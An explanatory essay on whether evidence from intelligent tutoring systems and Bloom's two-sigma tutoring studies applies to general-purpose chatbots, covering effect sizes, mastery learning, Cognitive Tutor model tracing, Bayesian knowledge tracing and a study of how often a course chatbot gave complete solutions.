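# Do the results of intelligent tutoring systems hold when the tutor is a general-purpose chatbot?

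## What intelligent tutoring systems, chatbots and effect sizes are

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is teaching software that checks each step of a student's work, gives prepared hints and chooses the next problem based on an estimate of what the student already knows. Researchers began building these systems around 1970 for subjects like algebra, physics and computer programming, and over the following decades they tested many of them against ordinary classroom teaching, often with good results. Since late 2022, students have also had chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can explain an algebra problem in conversation but can just as easily give the full solution. Some promoters of chatbots in education have cited the older findings on tutoring as evidence for chatbots. Whether those findings apply depends on which parts of the older tutoring raised scores, whether chatbots share those parts,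 and what students can later do without help.

### Tutoring systems and practice software

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), VanLehn described an ITS as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task and picks the next one. A task is usually a problem that takes the student several minutes or more. The inner loop runs once for each step within a task. A student who solves 3x + 5 = 20 by typing 3x = 15 and then x = 5 has taken two steps, and an ITS can respond to 3x = 15 even if the student never finishes the problem.

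The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, sold by Carnegie Learning, is an example used in high schools. Algebra classes typically used it two days a week and spent the other three on group work and projects. One problem might ask the student to fill in a table, plot points on a graph and solve an equation. The program immediately marks each entry right or wrong, and offers a hint when the student asks for one or makes two mistakes in a row. It also continually estimates how well the student has mastered each small piece of the subject. The next problem it assigns might draw mostly on pieces the student has mastered, plus two the student hasn't.

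VanLehn summarises an ethnographic study of a geometry predecessor of the program, in which students compared progress, helped their neighbours, and raised a hand for the teacher when neither the software nor their neighbours could help. Teachers liked this because it gave them time for students who needed a longer discussion. A school trial of Cognitive Tutor is therefore usually a trial of a timetabled course, taught partly by the software and partly by a teacher in the room.

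Computer-assisted learning (CAL) is a broader category that covers practice software with videos, exercises and fixed feedback, whether or not it checks each step as an ITS does. Much of this software has no inner loop, so it sets a problem, waits for the final answer, marks it and moves on. Older studies call this simpler software computer-assisted instruction (CAI), which was first used in classrooms in the 1960s. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) had to separate ITSs from CAI for *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review of 50 evaluations. They checked how evaluators and other experts had classified a program, and whether it helped learners during a problem or only after they had recorded a solution.

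That test is sensible, but it is not always easy to apply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) counted several commercial mathematics packages as ITS, including iLearn Math and Plato Algebra, although its search for the usual ITS terms had missed the studies of those packages. Two reviews of "intelligent tutoring" may therefore average somewhat different sets of programs. Cognitive Tutor is clearly an ITS, and it was by far the most common one, with more than 2,600 American schools using it by 2010.

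### Chatbots and guard-railed tutors

A general-purpose chatbot is a generative language model offered for any task, with no teaching design added. It has learned from very large amounts of text to compose a reply to whatever the user types. It can check a line of algebra or write the whole solution, depending on what the student asks for. It has no syllabus and doesn't require the student to attempt a problem before seeing the answer or to practise afterwards, so the student has to supply what VanLehn calls the outer loop.

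A guard-railed tutor is a generative model that its developers have instructed or trained to guide students and withhold direct answers. The best-known example is Khanmigo, from the online-lesson provider Khan Academy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares national school systems, also distinguishes general chatbots from tools made for learning. The OECD says the learning tools offer guided questions, hints and prompts about strategy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

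A guard-railed tutor can run on the same language model as a general-purpose chatbot, and the two products may differ only by a page or so of instructions. The tutor can therefore withhold answers as an ITS does but lack the other parts of an ITS, such as worked-out steps for each problem, a record of what the student has mastered, and a rule for choosing what comes next. Only some developers add these. The guard rail also works only inside the product, so a student who wants the answer can still get it from an ordinary chatbot.

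### Effect size

Trials of all these tools use different tests with different scales, and researchers put the results on a common footing with the effect size:

effect size = (average score of the tutored group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within one SD of the average.

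If students without the tutor average 60 on a test, with an SD of 15, an effect size of 0.3 means that tutored students score 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points more, or 64.5 on average. That score would move the average student from the 50th percentile among untutored students to about the 62nd. An effect size of 2.0 would add 30 points, raising the average to 90 and moving the average student to the 98th percentile.

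Kulik and Fletcher recount that researchers came to expect an effect of roughly 0.3 from CAI, and that many believed a human tutor could add 2.0 because of a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Percentiles understate the gap between the two. An effect of 2.0 is nearly seven times as large as one of 0.3, but it moves the student up only four times as many places, because a student near the top of the class has few others left to overtake.

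In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), the policy scholar Paul von Hippel cites a review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University, which found that most educational interventions produce effects of 0.1 SD or less. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews such evidence for the US Department of Education, considers effects of at least 0.25 SD important in practice. An effect of 0.3 SD is good by either standard, even if 4.5 points on a test sounds small. An effect of 2 SDs would be extraordinary, because it is more than twice the average gap in test scores between American children poor enough for free school lunches and children who pay full price.

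Dividing by the SD makes the effect size depend on how spread out the students' scores were to begin with. A gain of 4.5 points is an effect of 0.3 where the SD is 15. In a selective class, where scores are closer together and the SD is 9, the same gain is an effect of 0.5.

Reviewers also differ over which SD to use. Kulik and Fletcher prefer the comparison group's SD alone, because teaching can change the spread of scores, for instance by bringing a mixed class up to a uniformly high level. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper divide by the average of the two groups' SDs and can correct for small samples, a version known as Hedges' g. The choice seldom matters much. In the 36 studies for which Kulik and Fletcher could calculate effects both ways, the effects that pooled the two groups were 0.05 lower on average.

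The choice of test can matter much more. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper mention a 2001 evaluation by Shneyderman in which students taught algebra with Cognitive Tutor finished 0.22 SD ahead of their peers on average, but only 0.02 SD ahead on the statewide standardized test. The students and the software were the same in both comparisons. An effect size therefore depends on the test used, as well as on what the comparison group was doing in the meantime.

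### Scores with help and scores without it

Whether students could use the tool during the test matters just as much. Unassisted performance is what a student scores when the tutor or chatbot is not available. Suppose two classes practise the same algebra for a month. One uses a chatbot and averages 90 on its homework, while the other works without one and averages 70. Both then take a test on paper without a chatbot, and both average 60. The 20-point gap in homework was real, but it reflected what the students and the chatbot did together, and it disappeared when the students worked alone.

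Overreliance means using help in place of one's own thinking, so that assisted work improves but unassisted performance does not. A student who reads a full solution, closes it and then works the next problem alone has taken a lot of help but may have learned from it. Frequent requests for answers are therefore at most a warning sign. To establish overreliance, a researcher has to test students again without the tool.

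In their review of intelligent tutoring systems, Kulik and Fletcher included only studies that measured achievement in the same way in both groups. The comparison group had no tutoring software, so in effect both groups were tested without it. The review excluded measurements taken during the tutoring. It also excluded school grades, because different teachers may grade on different bases. Almost all of the effect sizes in the review, if not all, are therefore effects on unassisted performance, and they are not comparable to better marks on work that students did with a chatbot open.

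People let others do their thinking long before chatbots existed. VanLehn recalls that when he was a volunteer tutor in college, he sometimes suspected his students of playing dumb so that he would give them the solution. In Education Next, von Hippel describes well-meaning but "overly helpful" tutors who get assignments finished while the student understands little, which may raise grades for a while.

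Education Week (2026) reports that 70% of college students in one survey thought AI use may be harming their critical thinking. Heather Schwartz of the research organisation RAND told the publication that the students' belief doesn't prove harm, but that a handful of studies now show AI working "like a crutch for students".

Comparing the test scores of users and non-users comes closer to measuring a chatbot's effect on learning, but is still not enough. In 2025, PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, asked students about their chatbot use and tested them in science. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, students who used AI for specific tasks such as summarising or drafting texts scored around 20 points below those who did not, a gap the OECD equates with about a year of schooling. Weekly users who said they used AI more generally to help them learn did about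 as well as non-users.

The 20-point difference may be due to overreliance on chatbots, or weaker students may use them more often. OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, the chapter with the detailed results, warns that the pattern may reflect both who adopts AI and how AI affects them. Separating the two requires an experiment that randomly assigns students to use the chatbot and then takes it away.

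### Why the question arose

Researchers in the field hoped from the start that computers could match a personal tutor. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson write in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (1997) that researchers in the early 1970s took the human tutor as their model, and they cite Bloom's two SDs as a measure of what such a tutor might achieve. By 2001 Corbett was claiming that cognitive computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem" (sigma is the symbol for the SD).

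The same figure, which came from experiments with human tutors, was later used to promote a different kind of software, the generative AI chatbot. In May 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted the launch of Khanmigo with a talk titled "The Two Sigma Solution". When von Hippel reviewed the subject in early 2024, nobody had yet published evidence on how chatbot tutoring affects learning. He thought a gain of a third of an SD on a broad test, at low cost, would already be "a huge triumph".

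In the 2025 PISA survey, 46% of 15-year-olds across OECD countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,000 American secondary students by the education nonprofit Britebound. The most common use of AI for schoolwork was finding answers to homework problems, at 61%, while 51% used it to have difficult concepts explained, so many students must be using AI for both.

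## Where Bloom's two-sigma figure came from

The figure of two standard deviations comes from experiments by Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, two doctoral students at the University of Chicago. Their supervisor, Benjamin Bloom, reported it in his 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem". Sal Khan and other promoters of chatbots have repeated it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2023 that the difference between classroom education and one-to-one tutoring is "two standard deviations", according to Mathchops' *A Lesson For AI Tutors*.

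Bloom's essay contains a well-known graph with smooth curves for conventional classes, mastery learning and tutoring. Von Hippel, who went back to both dissertations for his article in Education Next, points out that Bloom drew the curves by hand to show what an effect of two SDs would look like, rather than fitting them to data. The essay also has a table of teaching methods with tutoring at the top, with an effect of 2.00. Bloom said he had adapted the table from one by Herb Walberg, a professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago, but Walberg had put the effect of tutoring at 0.40. Bloom kept that number under a narrower label, "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and took the 2.00 from his own students' work.

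### The experiments

Anania and Burke taught probability to fourth and fifth graders (about 9 to 11 years old) and cartography to eighth graders (about 13). They picked these topics because the students had not studied them before. They randomly assigned each student to a conventional class, a mastery-learning class or a tutor. Students had 11 40-minute lessons over three weeks, according to No More Marking's essay *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, whose author had read one of the two dissertations. Only a couple of hundred students took part in total.

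In mastery learning, students must reach a set score on a unit's quiz before starting the next unit. All the students in the experiments took a quiz at the end of each unit, and the conventional class then moved on. In the mastery class, students who fell short reviewed the unit and took another quiz. The tutored students followed the same routine with a tutor, who explained what they had missed before they took a second quiz with new questions. If they fell short again, they got more feedback and another quiz.

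On the final test, the tutored students scored about two standard deviations above the conventional class. The mastery class, which had no tutors, scored about one standard deviation above the conventional class.

The tutors were undergraduates studying education. They met the experimenter daily for a week beforehand to train in both tutoring and the subject. VanLehn pointed this out in his 2011 review of tutoring research (the blog Isegoria reproduces the passage) because people had often assumed that Bloom's result came from exceptionally expert tutors.

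VanLehn also found that in five of the six experiments Bloom had summarised from the two dissertations, each tutor worked with three students at a time. No More Marking attributes the groups of three to a shortage of tutors, at least in two of the grades. Anania's third experiment was the only one with one-to-one tutoring, and it produced an effect of 1.95. The effects in the other five were also close to 2.0, so sharing a tutor with two classmates seems to have made little difference. This is evidence against the view that the tutor's undivided attention was what mattered.

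### How much of the effect was tutoring

The mastery class makes it possible to split Bloom's figure in two. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, did the subtraction with the average effects from the two dissertations:

1.91 (mastery learning with a tutor) − 1.06 (mastery learning in a class) = 0.85 (the tutor's share)

Von Hippel rounds the two parts of the effect to 1.1 standard deviations for the mastery routine and 0.9 for the tutor, and Kulik and Fletcher give 1.2 and 0.8. In each version, more than half of the effect came from testing, feedback and retesting, which a teacher can do with a whole class. The mastery routine alone would move the average student from the 50th percentile to about the 86th, and adding a tutor would move that student to the 97th.

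Bloom knew about the extra quizzes but thought they hardly mattered, because tutored students needed very little corrective work. That is inconsistent with Anania's data, in which tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 points higher in week three. Some of that improvement may have been luck, since students who do badly on one quiz tend to do a little better on the next, but luck is unlikely to explain a 30-point gain.

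Olney and colleagues' subtraction assumes that the effects of tutoring and the mastery routine are independent and simply add up, which may not be true. Anania and Burke had no group with a tutor and no mastery routine, so nobody knows what their tutors would have achieved alone. The 0.85 is what a tutor added for students who were already getting quizzes and corrections. A good tutor notices mistakes as they happen, which is part of what the quizzes were for, so a tutor without quizzes might have had an effect larger than 0.85. If the tutors were useful mainly because they helped students correct mistakes the quizzes had found, the effect would have been smaller.

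There is also a case for not subtracting at all. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn describes a mastery rule as one more kind of feedback, which tutors can use if they control when a student moves on. On that view, the quizzes were part of the tutoring. But few human tutors have that control. VanLehn notes in the same chapter that most of them supplement a class whose teacher sets the curriculum, and that students often arrive with homework to get through.

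VanLehn's 2011 passage raises another objection, that tutored students had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on, while students in the mastery class needed only 80%. He thought this difference alone could account for the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel gives the threshold for tutored students as 80% in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's. The two accounts conflict on Anania, and VanLehn cites specific pages of her dissertation.

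Even if VanLehn has the thresholds right, I would not put much of the 0.85 down to them.

Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (which pools the results of many studies) in which raising the threshold from 80% to 90% had virtually no effect on learning. José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, is more inclined to think that strict thresholds help, but most of the difference Ricón describes is between courses that required 81–90% and courses that required more than 90%.

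### What else set the tutored students apart

The tutors' training went well beyond the subject matter. Burke thought the most important part may have been learning to manage feedback and correction. The tutors also learned to summarise often, go step by step, give enough examples, ask leading questions and praise progress. The teachers of the other two groups got no such training, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of better teaching technique. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that the training made a large difference. Olney and colleagues cite average effects of 0.41 for trained tutors and 0.36 for untrained ones. Von Hippel replies that the training in these experiments may have been unusually good.

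Tutored students also got more time than the conventional class. Burke estimated that the extra feedback and retesting took about an hour a week. If the experiments in both dissertations followed the timetable of 11 lessons of 40 minutes, the conventional class had roughly two and a half hours a week, and the tutored students had about 40% more.

The tutoring replaced the students' lessons on the topic, whereas most tutoring today supplements classes. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, which found that tutoring was about 50% more effective when it replaced class than when it supplemented class. At that ratio, an effect of 0.85 would shrink to a little under 0.6 for a student who sees a tutor after school.

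The final test probably mattered more than any of this. It covered only what the students had studied over the three weeks, and they had started with almost no knowledge of the material. A few good lessons can greatly raise a beginner's score on a short probability test, but they will barely raise a score on a state mathematics test, which draws on years of earlier work. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found an average tutoring effect of 0.84 on narrow tests that researchers had written for their own studies, and 0.27 on broader standardized tests. The tutors' share of Bloom's effect, 0.85, is almost exactly the average for a narrow test.

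The students also took the final test straight after the teaching, so the experiments did not measure how much they remembered later. Olney and colleagues measured this in a small trial. Over nine weeks, 34 tenth-grade biology students alternated between a computer tutor and human tutors who knew biology but had no special expertise in tutoring. Each session lasted about 35 minutes. Compared with topics the students had covered only in class, the human tutors' effect was 0.66 immediately afterwards and 0.39 on tests one to two weeks later. The computer tutor's effect fell by a similar amount. Some of the gain may come from the extra 35 minutes on the tutored topics, but the drop suggests that same-day tests can overstate how much students retain.

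### What human tutors usually achieve

Cohen, Kulik and Kulik published their review two years before Bloom's essay, and other scholars have cited it only half as often. The review covered 65 studies of tutoring in elementary and secondary schools. Von Hippel gives its average effect as 0.33, while Kulik and Fletcher give 0.40, even though James Kulik worked on both reviews. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation with 32 tutored students, found an effect of two standard deviations.

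*Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review of the field, reports that the tutors in those studies were schoolchildren. They therefore raised scores on narrow tests about as much as Bloom's trained undergraduates did, once the effect of the mastery routine is subtracted from the undergraduates' results.

Later reviews included only randomized trials. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020), a working paper, pooled 96 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. Von Hippel notes that none of the 96 reached two SDs. The 0.37 figure is still cited, but the published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), reports a lower average of 0.288 SD from 89 trials, with nearly the same result for reading and mathematics. Effects were largest when the tutors were teachers or paraprofessionals (trained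 staff without a teaching certificate), and when sessions took place during school at least three days a week.

Nickow and colleagues define tutoring as a supplement to class, so these averages cover only programmes of that kind. Anania's and Burke's experiments would not have met this definition.

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, reports an average effect of 0.79 for human tutors, about the same as for software that checks each step. The average comes from only ten comparisons of human tutoring with no tutoring, including Anania's one-to-one experiment. Kulik and Fletcher calculate that it falls to 0.68 without that experiment. They also compare VanLehn's result with four other reviews of human tutoring, which found averages from 0.30 to 0.60. The median of all five is 0.40.

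Tutoring effects are also smaller in larger programmes. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, collected 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42. Among American programmes that used standardized tests from outside the study, the average was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more.

Kraft and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. Larger programmes tend to have more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and their staff often carry out the plan less well. Small programmes often select similar students, and the smaller standard deviation of the students' scores may inflate the effect size.

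Two Chicago programmes that von Hippel describes show how much the effect of tutoring depends on how it is delivered. Between 2008 and 2012, four large school districts paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per student for tutoring, and students got an average of half an hour a week. Scores rose only in Chicago, by just 0.06 SD. Some of the city's high schools later hired Saga Education, which trained its tutors for 100 hours and had them work with two students at a time for 45 minutes a day. Mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. Even the largest of these gains was less than a fifth of Bloom's figure.

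### What Bloom got right

Hardly anyone who has looked at the evidence defends two SDs as a typical effect of tutoring, but defenders usually argue that tutoring still works well. Matthew Steinberg makes this argument in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. He calls Bloom's claim "a vast overstatement", but compares the published average of 0.29 SDs for tutoring with 0.13 to 0.20 for smaller classes, 0.08 to 0.09 for summer school and 0.05 for a longer school day or year. Steinberg is not neutral, since he directs research at Accelerate, an organisation that wants to expand effective tutoring. But the comparison is reasonable, and it supports Bloom's belief that tutoring is among the best things a school can offer. The ranking is less certain for very large tutoring programmes, whose average of 0.16 is within the range for smaller classes.

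The critics also accept that the gains in the dissertations were real. Von Hippel expected weak student work and instead found small but "nicely designed experiments". No More Marking agrees that the students improved by two standard deviations, and objects only to what people have concluded from that result.

Bloom thought schools could not afford a tutor for every child. The "problem" in his title was to find a way of teaching whole classes that came close to tutoring. His students' mastery classes produced more than half the gain of tutoring, 1.06 standard deviations compared with 2.00. Given Bloom's aim, the 1.06 deserved more attention than the better-known 2.00.

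The benefit of mastery learning also depends heavily on the test. Ricón cites a 1990 meta-analysis that found an average effect of about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters, but only 0.08 on standardized tests. An earlier review by the education researcher Robert Slavin, who kept only the studies he considered sound, found almost no effect. Adding the 0.08 to the 0.27 that Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found for tutoring on standardized tests gives 0.35. The sum is crude because the two numbers come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that Bloom's combination of tutoring and mastery learning might raise scores on a broad test by about a third of an SD.

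Ricón is more optimistic about the best cases, and thinks excellent tutors and excellent software can probably reach two SDs or more. That may be true on a narrow test of new material, where Anania and Burke already found effects that large, but the trials so far give little reason to expect it on broad tests.

### A fair benchmark

The target for a new tutor should depend on the test and on how many students use the tutor. On a broad standardized test, which students take alone, a chatbot or any other tutor that raised scores by about 0.3 SD over ordinary teaching would match a good human tutoring programme. For a product that a school district gives to thousands of students, 0.15 to 0.2 SD is a fairer target, because human tutoring at that scale has not done better on average.

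Short experiments need a higher benchmark. When students study a new topic for a few days or weeks and then take a test the researchers wrote, human tutors have had an average effect size of around 0.8, and many of those tutors were children. A chatbot that achieves 0.8 under the same conditions has matched ordinary tutoring. A newspaper report that it had doubled or tripled the effect of human tutors would be comparing it with results from a harder kind of test. Any tutor is likely to have a smaller effect if the researchers wait a week or two before testing.

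The comparison group should also get the same quizzes, corrections and study time as the tutored students. Bloom's mastery classes gained more than one standard deviation without tutors, so if only the tutored students get quizzes and retests, the measured effect of tutoring will also include the gain from those.

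## How a tutoring system gives help, and how a chatbot does

Anania's and Burke's students got quizzes and corrections only at the end of a unit. An intelligent tutoring system builds both into the practice, while a general-purpose chatbot leaves them to the student. The equation 3x + 5 = 20 illustrates the difference.

### One equation in a tutoring system

Each Cognitive Tutor contains a small expert program that can solve the tutor's problems in the same ways students do (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, *Modeling Student Knowledge*, 2000). The program's knowledge is a collection of if–then rules. For example, if the goal is to solve for x and the equation has the form ax = b, one rule divides both sides by a. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, the program first uses another rule to subtract 5 from both sides.

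When the student types a line, the software works out which rules apply at that point and which lines they would produce. If the student enters one of those lines, such as 3x = 15, the software accepts it, assumes the student used the rule that produces it, and waits for the next line. A student who adds 5 instead of subtracting it will enter 3x = 25, which no rule produces, and the software immediately marks it wrong. Corbett and colleagues call this model tracing because the software follows the student's own path through the problem. Many problems have several correct paths, and the student may take any that the rules cover.

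Designers can also add descriptions of common mistakes to the model, so that the software can explain what went wrong. The tutors in the 2000 paper alert a student who types the right answer into the wrong cell of a table, but they generally don't try to diagnose misconceptions, because the designers wanted students to do as much of the reasoning as possible.

This matters less than it sounds, because human tutors rarely diagnose misconceptions either. In his chapter on human tutoring, VanLehn cites research in which tutors given detailed information about a student's misconceptions typically taught no better. Tutors did teach better when researchers told them which correct skills the student still lacked, and a Cognitive Tutor tracks this.

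Checking each step also shows the student where a solution went wrong. In the algebra example, a student who has written 3x = 25 will go on to x = 25/3. Software that marks only answers would reject 25/3 without showing which line was at fault. The faulty line is easy to find in a two-line solution, but much harder to find in a ten-line physics problem. *Interaction plateau*, from the research centre LearnLab, compares two programs for physics homework. Andes checks each step, while WebAssign has students work on paper and enter only the final answer.

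If the student asks for help, Corbett and colleagues' tutors usually have three levels of advice for each step. For the first step of 3x + 5 = 20, the hints might be:

1. Try to get the term with x on its own.
2. To remove a number that has been added to a term, subtract that number from both sides.
3. Subtract 5 from both sides and enter 3x = 15.

The third hint, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step. The student still has to type it in, but that takes no algebra. Some students click past the first two hints to reach it.

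### The assistance dilemma

A student who is stuck can get too little help or too much. If the software only repeats that 3x = 25 is wrong, the student may start guessing or give up. If it shows 3x = 15 at once, the student finishes the problem without practising the step they got wrong. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who both worked on Cognitive Tutors, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. No fixed amount of help solves it, because a student's needs change as they improve.

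Good human tutors adjust for this. VanLehn describes a common pattern in which the tutor first solves most of a problem while explaining it, then lets the student take over with the help of prompts and hints, and gradually withdraws those too. Expert tutors leave as much of the work as they can to the student. Novice tutors explain more, and sometimes prompt so heavily that students make fewer errors but also learn less. A chatbot could reduce both errors and learning even further, since it can remove nearly all the errors from a piece of homework.

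VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton (1975) in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children gained the most when tutors gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, with results that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A chatbot that writes out a full solution gives much the same kind of help. However, three tutors are thin evidence, and a student can reread a written algebra solution, which a small child cannot do with a demonstration.

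The hint sequence in a Cognitive Tutor is a compromise. Students get hints only when they ask, and the first hint gives little away, but the last one (the bottom-out hint) gives the answer so that nobody stays stuck. A student who needed the bottom-out hint will soon get another problem to practise the same rule. Giving away one answer does limited harm if the software keeps returning to the skill.

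### How the software decides what comes next

To decide when a student has practised a rule enough, Cognitive Tutors use Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method that Corbett and Anderson presented in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). For every student and every rule, the software keeps an estimate of the probability that the student has learned the rule. It updates the estimate each time the student reaches a step that needs the rule. The method assumes that a student either knows a rule or doesn't, and it uses four numbers:

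- the prior, which is the probability that the student knew the rule before the first problem
- the slip rate (S), which is the probability that a student who knows the rule gets the step wrong anyway
- the guess rate (G), which is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right
- the learning rate (T), which is the probability that a student who doesn't yet know the rule learns it from one attempt

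If L is the current estimate, the software first calculates K, the probability that the student already knew the rule, given what the student has just done:

after a correct step: K = L(1 − S) ÷ [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a mistake: K = LS ÷ [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule from this attempt:

new estimate = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose that for the rule "subtract the added number from both sides" the prior is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. Out of 100 such students, 40 know the rule, and 36 of them get the step right. The other 60 don't know it, but 12 of them guess correctly. Of the 48 correct answers, 36 come from students who knew the rule, so K is 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79.

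After a second correct answer, the calculation starts from 0.79 instead of 0.40, so K is 0.94 and the new estimate is just over 0.95. Cognitive Tutors count a rule as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95. Each section of the course introduces a set of rules, and the student keeps getting problems until every rule in the set reaches that threshold. Under this requirement, called the mastery rule, every step of practice also serves as a test.

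The table shows how the estimate moves for different students, all starting at 0.40.

| Answers | Estimate after each answer |
|---|---|
| right, right | 0.79, 0.95 |
| right, wrong, right, right | 0.79, 0.42, 0.80, 0.96 |
| wrong, right, right, right | 0.22, 0.62, 0.90, 0.98 |
| copied, copied (both correct) | 0.79, 0.95 |

A student who makes one mistake here, on either the first or second problem, has to solve two extra problems. Human tutors are about as demanding. VanLehn cites a study in which tutors typically moved to the next type of problem after a student had solved two or three of the current type correctly.

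Designers set the four numbers to the values that best fit earlier students' right and wrong answers. Corbett and colleagues' tutors then adjust the numbers for each student, based on how many mistakes the student makes on a short set of required problems. In the example, the software would predict that a student at 0.95 has about an 87% chance of getting the next such step right, because even students who know a rule sometimes slip.

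In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) write that tutoring software still widely uses Bayesian knowledge tracing because teachers can understand its estimates, although newer methods predict students' answers more accurately. They tested the 0.95 threshold with records from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Rori had no mastery rule, so students could move to the next lesson whatever their estimate was.

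Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more averaged 83% in the next lesson, while those between 0.95 and 0.98 averaged 69%. Most of that gap exists because some students do better in every lesson. It shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4 when Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between students and between problems. A stricter threshold may therefore help a little, but the records cannot prove that extra practice would have produced even the 4 points.

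### Why copied answers count as mastery

One weakness of the method, shown in the last row of the table, is that the update depends only on whether a step was right. If a student copies two correct lines from a friend, or from a chatbot in another window, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.79 and then 0.95. The software then treats the rule as mastered and moves the student towards harder material, even if the student can't do the step alone.

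Even with an assumed learning rate of zero, two copied answers would raise the estimate to 0.93, because almost all of the rise comes from treating correct steps as evidence of knowledge. Tutoring software records every hint request, so it can discount answers that come from its own hints, but it has no record of outside help.

The method also assumes that a student who has learned a rule never forgets it. A student who honestly reaches 0.95 on Tuesday may have lost part of the skill by an exam in June, so even an accurate estimate describes only what the student could do at the end of practice.

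### The same equation in a chatbot

A student who pastes 3x + 5 = 20 into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for x can expect one reply that subtracts 5, divides by 3 and gives x = 5. The conversation can end there. The chatbot may have access to earlier conversations, but it keeps no running estimate of how well the student knows each algebra skill and has no rule for deciding when the student has mastered one.

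*Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), Google's announcement of Gemini's learning mode, shows two replies to a physics homework problem side by side. Ordinary Gemini supplied the information at once, while the learning mode began to break the problem into steps.

The difference matters even when the student has made an attempt. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation as an example. A student asks whether x = 2. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 back into the equation, and the student would find that 3 × 2 + 5 is 11, not 20. A bad tutor replies that x = 5 and writes out the derivation, a reply the paper calls "correct, clear, and pedagogically harmful".

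That judgement is too strong when applied to a single reply. A full solution is a worked example, and VanLehn cites evidence that students learn well from worked examples if they explain each line to themselves. LearnLab says that when students have a solved problem beside a similar one, some copy each step, while others work out each step and then check it against the example. It counts the second approach as equivalent to step-by-step instruction. A disciplined student can use a chatbot's solution this way and get much of what a tutoring system provides. A Cognitive Tutor also gets less disciplined students to attempt the steps, while a chatbot lets them decide whether to do so.

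### What one chatbot gave its students

In an introductory AI course at an American university, the chatbot mostly gave explanations and finished solutions. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students working on seven programming assignments in the 2024–25 academic year. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

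| Type of reply | What the student gets | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | a complete solution, ready to use | 55.2% |
| Explaining | an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Hinting | a relevant concept or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| Prompting | a request to think or try | 2.0% |
| Minimal | no real help with the task | 2.2% |

Solving and explaining together made up more than 95% of the replies. These replies did not necessarily all give away the answer, because an explanation that leaves the student to apply a method is close to the second hint in a Cognitive Tutor. But the chatbot hardly ever started with less help than that, and only 43 of the 14,637 replies were hints.

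The share of complete solutions is probably an underestimate. Lee and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies and checked a sample of 300 against human judgements. The model had labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations, but only 9 explanations as complete solutions. They also counted only replies that a student answered, which excludes the last reply in each of the 2,214 conversations. Some of those last replies may have been the finished code the student wanted.

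The students' requests explain part of the result. On a scale from 0 (minimal help) to 4 (a complete solution), replies to requests for writing or code averaged 3.72. Replies to questions about concepts still averaged 3.38, so the chatbot gave direct help even to students who were trying to understand something.

The type of reply was related to what students did next. Their most common next message was another request to write something after a complete solution (30%) and a question about a concept after an explanation (41%). Students who want to understand the material also ask for explanations in the first place, so this pattern doesn't establish that explanations make students curious or that solutions make them dependent. Lee and colleagues warn that their data cannot show the direction of influence.

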